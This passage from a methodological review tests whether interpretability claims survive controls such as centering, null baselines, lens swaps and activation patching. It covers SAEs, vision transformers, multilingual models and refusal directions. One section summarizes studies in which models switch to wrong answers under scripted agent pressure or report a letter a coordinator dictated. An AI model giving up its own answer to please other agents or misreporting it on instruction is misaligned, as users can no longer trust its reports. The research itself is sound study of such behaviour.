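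The bigger problem is that the archetypal runs all started from the same dictionary, while ordinary SAEs started from random ones. *Ablating Archetypes* separates the effect of the shared start from that of the archetypal method by starting an ordinary SAE from that same dictionary. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched vectors from two runs, with centered data throughout.

| Type of SAE | Starting dictionary | Image model | Language model |
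|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary | Shared | 0.068 | 0.112 |

After centering, the archetypal SAE is still more stable than an ordinary SAE with a random initialization, so centering alone would not have overturned the claim. But with the same initialization, the ordinary SAE is more stable than the archetypal one.

In another test, each SAE started from a different random dictionary. After 50 million tokens, the distance between two ordinary SAEs had fallen to about 0.17, compared with 0.35 for two archetypal ones, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence rather than causing it. These experiments cover one layer of one small language model and one class of images, with one group of settings, so archetypal SAEs might do better elsewhere. The original comparison still can't support the claim, because two runs that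 begin with identical dictionaries have a distance of 0 before any training.

### A depth pattern in vision transformers

Centering can also make a pattern look clearer than it is. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) compares the hidden states of different patches of the same image in three sizes of vision transformer. It describes a "Cliff-Plateau-Climb" pattern, in which similarity drops at the start, stays low through the middle layers and rises again at the end. Krishna Kumar writes that centering reveals this pattern more clearly, but his numbers only partly support this. The table gives the average cosine between patches. The middle block is the seventh of 12 in the small and base models and the 13th of 24 in the large one.

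| Model | Score | Patches alone | With positions added | Middle block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Raw | 0.325 | 0.191 | 0.242 | 0.517 |
| Small | Centered | 0.020 | −0.002 | 0.084 | 0.012 |
| Base | Raw | 0.540 | 0.210 | 0.238 | 0.686 |
| Base | Centered | 0.021 | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Large | Raw | 0.295 | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.481 |
| Large | Centered | 0.021 | −0.005 | 0.023 | 0.111 |

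The raw scores rise at the end in all three models, but after centering, only the large model's rise is still substantial. In the small model, similarity peaks at the middle block and then falls. In the base model, it never exceeds 0.014 once position information has been added. Krishna Kumar's own count puts all 12 of the base model's layers in the plateau, so none are left for a final rise.

The low values on the plateau are also almost guaranteed. Krishna Kumar subtracted the average patch of each image. If the centered vectors are equally long, an image with the usual 196 patches scores −0.005, the floor of $-1/(n-1)$ described earlier, whatever the model has computed. Many of the plateau values lie between −0.005 and −0.003.

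The average cosine can exceed this floor only if the patches differ in length, so even the rise in the large model is ambiguous. Suppose one patch is 70 times as long as the others and all directions are unrelated. Centering then shifts the other 195 patches in the direction opposite to the long one, and the average cosine becomes about 0.11, the same as in the large model's last block. Several less extreme outliers could have a similar effect.

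Krishna Kumar interprets the final rise as patches reaching a consensus about what the image shows. Subtracting each image's own mean also removes the evidence for such a consensus, because anything that all patches of an image agree on is part of that mean. Subtracting a single mean over many images would be a better control, because it would remove the layer's general offset but keep what is specific to each image.

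### Sharing between languages

A similar question is whether multilingual models use the same internal representations for different languages. In 2025, Shani and Basirat proposed a score to measure this. They keep the principal components that hold 98% of the variance, fit a cluster to each language, and count the tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own.

Holmström and colleagues compared this score with three others on 21 models. In every model with a high cluster score, only two components were left at the layer with the highest score. Those two components contained almost no information about language, as described earlier, so the languages' clusters overlapped whether or not the rest of the hidden state separated them. The score also failed to detect sharing between languages when the variance was spread over many directions. The multilingual model XGLM-4.5B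 scored 0.03, the same as the mostly English OPT-6.7B, but was better at applying a task learned in English to other languages (0.55 against 0.41).

The most reliable alternative was interlingual local overlap (ILO), which measures how much each token's five nearest neighbors in the full space mix languages. Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) instead correlates each coordinate's values on translated sentences. The table shows how well the four scores predicted transfer from English, averaged over five tasks.

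| Score | Correlation with transfer | Controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | p-value within model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Cluster score | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| Linear CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

Centering changed ILO by only 0.003 on average, which makes sense because a constant offset often barely changes which neighbors are closest. Holmström and colleagues attribute CKA's poor result to the direction that all hidden states share, but this is doubtful because linear CKA centers its data by definition. The cause could instead be a few directions with very large variance, or the limited number of inputs (1,012 sentences).

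The correction therefore improved the original account. Holmström and colleagues distinguish concentrated, distributed and minimal sharing, instead of only separating models that share representations from those that don't. In the concentrated group, which includes Qwen3 and the larger BLOOM models, ILO also confirms that sharing peaks in the middle layers. The link with transfer is less certain than the correlation of 0.90 suggests, because the 21 models come from only five families. Without OPT, the correlation falls to 0.78. Transfer may also depend on much the same language mixing that ILO measures, which would favor ILO in this comparison.

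### Refusal and moral judgment

Safety researchers also use similarity scores, for example to investigate whether a model's refusal of harmful requests draws on its representation of morality. They typically represent each concept by a direction, the difference between the average hidden states for two kinds of prompt, and then compare directions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes how such comparisons went wrong in his own research program.

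One analysis used a null baseline of random directions drawn with the same covariance as the hidden states. This is normally a stricter test than using evenly spread directions, but it fails when one coordinate dominates. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate held 59% of the variance, so most random directions nearly lined up with it. The 95th percentile of the cosine between random directions was 0.995, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3, where the largest coordinate held only 1.4% of the variance. Qwen's directions for "ethics" and "moral" had a cosine of 0.90, which is high but well within the range expected under this null.

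To correct this, he standardized the hidden states and excluded attention sinks before recomputing both the directions and the null. The effective number of directions in use (the quantity inside IsoScore's formula) rose from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama-3.1-8B. In OLMo-3, the conclusions were the same with and without standardization.

Standardization didn't solve a separate problem at the last token before the model's answer, where Reblitz-Richardson measured the decision to refuse. Hidden states there varied along only about 9 to 15 effective directions in the four models he tested. In OLMo-3, he measured how much of a direction lay within a subspace built from moral concepts. Moral directions he had left out of the subspace should have scored high, but they scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low score for refusal at this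 token therefore can't show that refusal is unrelated to morality, because the test doesn't detect even known moral directions.

He found that the refusal and moral-judgment directions at this token had low cosines with each other, at most 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama. He interprets this as active separation, but the evidence is too weak to show that. In about 15 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so roughly 30% of random pairs would fall within ±0.10. The safer conclusion is that he found no link between the two directions. Showing that moral judgment doesn't affect refusal would require an intervention.

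### Verdicts on the claims

In the table, "sharpened" means the corrected analysis supports a more detailed version of the claim, and "narrowed" means it supports only part of the claim. The last two rows cover claims about model convergence and layer redundancy from the discussion of similarity between layers.

| Claim | Main control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Words become more context-specific in higher layers | Deleting five coordinates | Narrowed: any increase is much milder |
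| GPT-2's last layer is almost maximally context-specific | Deleting five coordinates | Overturned |
| Late layers lose word meaning | Standardization | Overturned for averaged word vectors |
| Middle layers compress information | Removing the first token's massive activation | Narrowed: the dip mostly reflects one very long vector |
| Middle layers give better embeddings than the last layer | Larger models and trained classifiers | Standing |
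| Archetypal SAEs learn more stable dictionaries | Equal starting conditions, with centering | Overturned in the settings tested |
| Image patches become more alike in the last layers | Centering within each image | Narrowed: a clear rise only in the large model |
| Multilingual models share representations between languages | Nearest neighbors in the full space | Sharpened: three patterns of sharing |
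| Models actively separate refusal from moral judgment | Chance level in about 15 dimensions | Narrowed: no link detected |
| More capable models represent the world more similarly | Shuffled inputs | Narrowed: mainly to which inputs are close neighbors |
| Layers with similar inputs and outputs are redundant | Deleting the layers | Narrowed: to certain tasks |

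## Which published claims based on vocabulary readouts survive a change of lens?

Claims based on vocabulary readouts are harder to check than claims based on similarity. Centering removes a known vector, so researchers can measure how much it contributed to a similarity score. Switching lenses replaces the whole readout, and a disagreement between two lenses doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. Researchers can learn more by checking what a lens returns when the information it should detect is absent, and by altering the model's hidden states to see how its output changes.

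### Do early layers guess frequent words?

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* claims that early layers make statistical guesses that are mostly very common words, and that later layers refine them into words that fit the context. The researchers applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B while the models continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the lens's top tokens were among the ten most common in Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these first-layer guesses differed from the final prediction.

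Under the logit lens, early layers show mostly rare tokens instead of common words, probably because of the failed decoding described earlier. The claim therefore depends on the tuned lens, which would return common words even if its output were unrelated to its input.

The researchers offer three arguments against this possibility. One is that the lens's average probabilities match those of the final layer, but the best constant readout would also match those perfectly, as shown earlier. Another is that training uses the same loss at every layer, so a bias toward common words should appear at every layer. This doesn't follow, because a lens relies on its learned constant only where the hidden state contains little information about the output, mainly in early layers.

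The third argument rests on an experiment. The researchers retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. In early layers, "the" was still the second most common top token, as it had been before. How much this shows depends on what exactly they reduced. Suppose they gave the probability of "the" a weight $w$ of 1/1,000 in the loss and left every other token's weight at 1. The best constant readout is then

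$$q(v) \propto w_v\,\bar p(v)$$

where $\bar p(v)$ is the token's average final probability. "The" makes up 4% to 5% of the text, so its probability would fall to about 0.005%. If it still ranked first in many contexts, the hidden state would probably be responsible, although a single added vector can't adjust each token's probability independently.

But the researchers also describe the change as a lower "update frequency", which could mean that they skipped most training positions where "the" was the prediction. The model gives "the" a sizable probability at many other positions, such as those where "a" is slightly more probable. A constant readout would learn from those positions and could still rank "the" near the top. In either case, the experiment covers only one of the ten tokens.

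The lens can't be completely constant, because a constant lens would show the same token for every passage. It may still use little more than the current token, since a translator can learn which common word usually follows that token. The controls described earlier, a constant-only lens and hidden states shuffled between texts, would show how much of the 75% comes from the hidden states.

The high rate of revision is not enough to show that the model refines its early predictions. A readout that always returned "the" would disagree with the final prediction whenever the model predicted anything else, so it would also appear to undergo massive refinement.

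The same problem affects the study's finding that models predict function words early. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so around layer 20. A readout that ranked "the" first whatever the input would produce much the same gap. A fair baseline would be the rank of "the" at the same layer in passages where the model ends up predicting something else.

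Token frequency can't easily explain the results for facts. In three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens may need less computation, as the study concludes, but the translator could also have learned that "City" often follows "York". An untrained network with its own translator, as described earlier, would show how much the translator contributes.

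### Two phases in multiple-choice answers

The same study claims that models answer multiple-choice questions in two phases. Under the tuned lens, the valid options rise to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the layers, and the model chooses among them in the remaining layers. The researchers tested this claim without a lens, using activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and records how the output changes.

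In one experiment, the hidden state at the answer position was taken while the model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, then inserted at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter after patches in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after patches in later layers.

This is good evidence that the model settles on a set of possible answers partway through. The tuned lens predicted the layer of the switch well in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B it predicted too late a layer, because invalid tokens such as "neutral" and lowercase letters stayed among the top ranks.

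The patching doesn't show that the model chooses among the options later, because the results would look the same if it settled on "positive" at the same moment as it settled on the two options. Patching between two questions with the same options would be a better test. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, did something close to this with reading-comprehension questions that Gemma-3-4B answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. They copied the answer-position state from the successful run into the failing one.

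Patching layer 16 of 34 reproduced the successful run's answer on 30% of questions, and patching layer 17 reproduced it on 80%. When the patched states came from unrelated questions, the rate stayed at 28%, close to the 25% expected by chance with four options. In this model, the choice was mostly determined halfway through the layers. That doesn't contradict the results for Pythia, but it makes a long phase of deliberation in the second half less likely to be a general rule.

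### Do multilingual models work in English?

When Llama-2 translates the French "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens shows the English word "flower" at intermediate layers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied this effect with three tasks: translating a word, repeating a word, and filling in a word missing from a sentence. They chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of both words directly from the lens.

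When the 80-layer Llama-2 translated into Chinese, the lens's distribution was nearly uniform up to layer 40. The English word dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word dominated in the last ten layers. Noise can't explain the English word's dominance, because a uniform distribution over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give each token a probability of only 0.003%.

Wendler and colleagues found that only a small part of the hidden state affects the vocabulary scores during the English stage. They suggest that the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to others, and don't conclude that the model first translates into English. About 90% of Llama-2's training data is English. Tokenization may also contribute to the English stage. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese probability rose alongside the English one, whereas the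 English probability rose first for German, French and Russian, in which many test words had no token of their own.

The tuned lens is poorly suited to testing this claim because it is trained to match the model's final output. For example, a hidden state might give "flower" a logit of 6 under the logit lens, its Chinese translation 4 and an unrelated Chinese word 1, while also containing a component that marks Chinese as the target language. The tuned lens can learn to turn this component into 3 extra points for every Chinese token, which raises the translation to 7 and the unrelated word to 4 but leaves "flower" at 6. The top token is then Chinese, although the hidden state is the same. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because training would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

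In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods, including the logit lens and the tuned lens, to the same hidden states, covering up to 12 models and 27 languages. They also fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each language's hidden states at each layer and checked which distribution a new hidden state matched best. In later layers, the logit lens gave English the most weight, while the tuned lens and the fitted distributions favored the languages used in the task.

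None of these methods is neutral. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that the tuned lens partly replaces intermediate evidence with the final language, as in the example above. The clusters come from text in known languages, so they are likely to reflect whatever still identifies the input language, including its script. They also follow Shani and Basirat's approach, and Holmström and colleagues found that a score based on that approach can fail when a few directions dominate the variance. The logit lens has its own bias in open-ended text. The researchers used it to generate short continuations and classified their language, but if the vocabulary is mostly English, even a poor readout may look English. Wendler and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it looks for one specific word.

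Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which method best reflects the model's computation. Their comparison between models is more informative because it keeps the method fixed. In logit-lens readouts of translations between languages other than English, English was a strong competitor in Llama-2, a weaker one in the multilingual Aya-23, and weaker still in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. This supports the view that the English stage depends on training data and isn't a general property of multilingual models. Ostrow and colleagues still cite the English stage as established for multilingual models in general.

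### Interventions on language

Interventions provide evidence that doesn't depend on choosing between lenses. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small". The Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" in English alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced these English directions with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

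The English-labeled directions therefore affected a Chinese answer. But a direction for the concept of bigness, shared by all languages, would have the same effect, and the lens would label it "big" if that were the nearest token. The example fits Wendler and colleagues' idea of concepts biased toward English at least as well as it fits literal processing in English.

In another experiment, the same researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model said the passage was in French when asked to name its language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. So the lens can read a language name correctly without that name controlling the language of the output.

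Qian and Scherrer used activation patching to find out when language and content take effect. They chose texts that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the hidden state at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one. As controls, they used the state from a different text, the average state over all good runs, and the average difference between good and bad runs. If a control works as well as the state from the same text, the patch must transfer something other than the text's content.

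In Gemma-3-4B, patches from prompts that asked for English began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16. The researchers scored the outputs with chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Against the English reference, patching with a state from the same text raised the score over the unpatched output by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16. A state from a different text raised it by 7.8 and 28.5 points, so the content of the text made no difference. The matching state began to do better at layer 17. In a separate set of pairs with the same target language, its lead over the mismatched state grew from 0.4 points at layer 16 to 4.4 at layer 17. The table shows where each effect began in the three models tested.

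| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English builds up over several layers, so the first two stages are less distinct.

Qian and Scherrer interpret the first stage as an English default, but their patches support a weaker claim. The inserted states came from prompts that requested English, so the patches show that a request for English takes effect early, but not that a request for Ukrainian passes through English first. A logit lens check found the same timing, but it isn't independent evidence about what the logit lens shows.

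The evidence for the last stage is also weak. The layers in the table come from pairs of closely related languages, and in Gemma the patches switched at most 12% of outputs from Norwegian to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. They switched 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, which is written in a different script.

### Correct answers that later layers override

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models prompts with worked examples whose answers were either correct or incorrect. They used the logit lens to decode a prediction from each layer. The two kinds of prompt led to similar predictions in early layers, but the predictions diverged sharply at a "critical layer", after which accuracy declined for prompts with incorrect examples. Middle layers were therefore sometimes more accurate than the model's output.

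This claim is less vulnerable to lens bias than the claim about frequent words. Halawi and colleagues used the same lens at the same layer for both kinds of prompt, so a constant error would affect both equally and couldn't by itself make their results diverge. A constant readout would also give every question the same answer, leaving accuracy near chance on a balanced test.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM-560M and two sizes of GPT-Neo, on which the logit lens works badly. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy after incorrect examples peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer of all three models, then fell to chance, which is about 0.33 with three possible labels. The peak is modest, and choosing the best of many layers inflates it somewhat. But training pushes the tuned lens toward the final output, which is often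 wrong here, so the lens's bias should make correct answers harder to find.

An intervention also supports the claim that late layers override a better answer. Halawi and colleagues identified attention heads in late layers that copy wrong answers from the examples, and removing these "false induction heads" reduced the decline. This doesn't show that removing the heads is a safe way to improve accuracy. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) finds that related heads help models with tasks such as solving ciphers, and warns that removing them could harm useful abilities.

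A lens's failure to find a correct answer in a middle layer is weak evidence that the model never had one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tried to read a model's own multiple-choice answer after a coordinator had told the model to report a different letter. At a layer fixed in advance, the model's own letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases, even though the researchers knew it differed from the coordinator's.

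### A control entity for unspoken steps

Replacing the intermediate steps that the Jacobian lens finds can change a model's answer. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these replacements produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Replacing the intermediate step also took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than replacing the answer, which suggests that the step comes first.

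These results show that the readouts are often useful, but not how often a lens would show a plausible entity by chance. If the missing step is a country, for example, a lens that ranked all countries highly would seem to find it every time. Ni and Zou measured the rate of such chance matches directly in a study of whether AI agents abandon their own reasoning when others disagree.

Their questions have an unspoken "bridge". To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the building to Spain, then to Madrid. The model first answered alone. Three scripted agents then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. Just before its second answer, Ni and Zou checked whether the bridge was among the lens's top 100 tokens. They did the same for a control entity, the bridge from an unrelated question in the same category.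 The score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{hit}_{100}(\text{bridge}) - \mathrm{hit}_{100}(\text{control})\big]$$

where $\mathrm{hit}_{100}$ is 1 if the entity is in the top 100 and 0 otherwise, and the average covers questions and layers. A lens that raised all countries equally would score 0.

The control matters because uniform chance is far too low a baseline. The top 100 tokens are at most 0.08% of these models' vocabularies, but in development tests on Qwen3.5-4B the control entity was among them 2% to 5% of the time, at least 25 times the uniform rate.

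Ni and Zou also chose the layers in advance, using separate development questions, so they couldn't pick the layers that looked best in the final data. The table gives the scores for models that switched to the wrong answer. The last column shows the Jacobian lens's score when the researchers hid the model's first answer from the lens.

| Model | Layers used | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, first answer hidden |
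|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32 and 34–40 of 42 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17–23 of 32 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The bridge was readable well above the control in three models, and in all four when the first answer was hidden. All the layers are in the second half of the network, so the results don't cover early layers. They are consistent with Barez and colleagues' finding that the Jacobian lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth in Sonnet 4.5.

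A control entity doesn't rule out simple association, since "Sagrada Familia" may make Spain readable even if the model isn't working anything out. Another of Ni and Zou's tests makes this explanation less likely. When a coordinator ordered the model to state a wrong answer, the bridge's score fell from 0.73 to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other three models, although the building's name was still in the text. The bridge apparently becomes readable mainly when the task calls for computing it.

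The comparison between the lenses is weaker. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou selected layers where the Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens on the development questions. Their original rule for Qwen3.6-27B would have selected only layer 62, where the lenses differed by just 0.06. Gemma is a fairer test because the rule for choosing its layers did not use the logit lens.

The result for Gemma depends on the cutoff of 100 tokens. When the researchers compared the ranks of the bridge and the control directly, the Jacobian lens was still better than the logit lens in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, but no better in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly worse in Gemma. In Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma, the logit lens also ranks the bridge above the control, but mostly outside the top 100.

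A bridge can also be readable without influencing the answer. Ni and Zou strengthened the bridge's direction in models that had switched to the wrong answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for a control bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. It had no effect in Llama or Gemma, although the bridge was about as readable in Gemma as in Qwen3.6-27B. Ni and Zou chose the best strength after seeing the results, so the smaller effect in Qwen3.6-27B is uncertain.

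### Verdicts on the readout claims

The categories are the same as for the similarity claims. None of the vocabulary-readout claims is overturned, partly because disagreement between two lenses rarely shows that the first is wrong.

| Claim | Main control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers guess frequent words and later layers refine them | Logit lens, and less training on "the" | Narrowed: true of the tuned lens's output, which its learned constant may largely explain |
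| Models settle on the valid options before choosing among them | Activation patching between tasks | Narrowed: the options are in place partway through, but the timing of the choice is unclear |
| Multilingual models process other languages through English | Other readouts, and interventions | Narrowed: concepts lean toward English in models trained mostly on English |
| Correct answers appear in middle layers and later layers override them | Tuned lens on three more models, and removing attention heads | Standing |
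| Lenses can read unspoken intermediate steps | Control entity in layers fixed in advance | Sharpened: mainly in later layers, and when the model has a reason to compute the step |
| The Jacobian lens finds steps that the logit lens misses | Comparing ranks without a cutoff | Narrowed: a clear advantage in two of four models |
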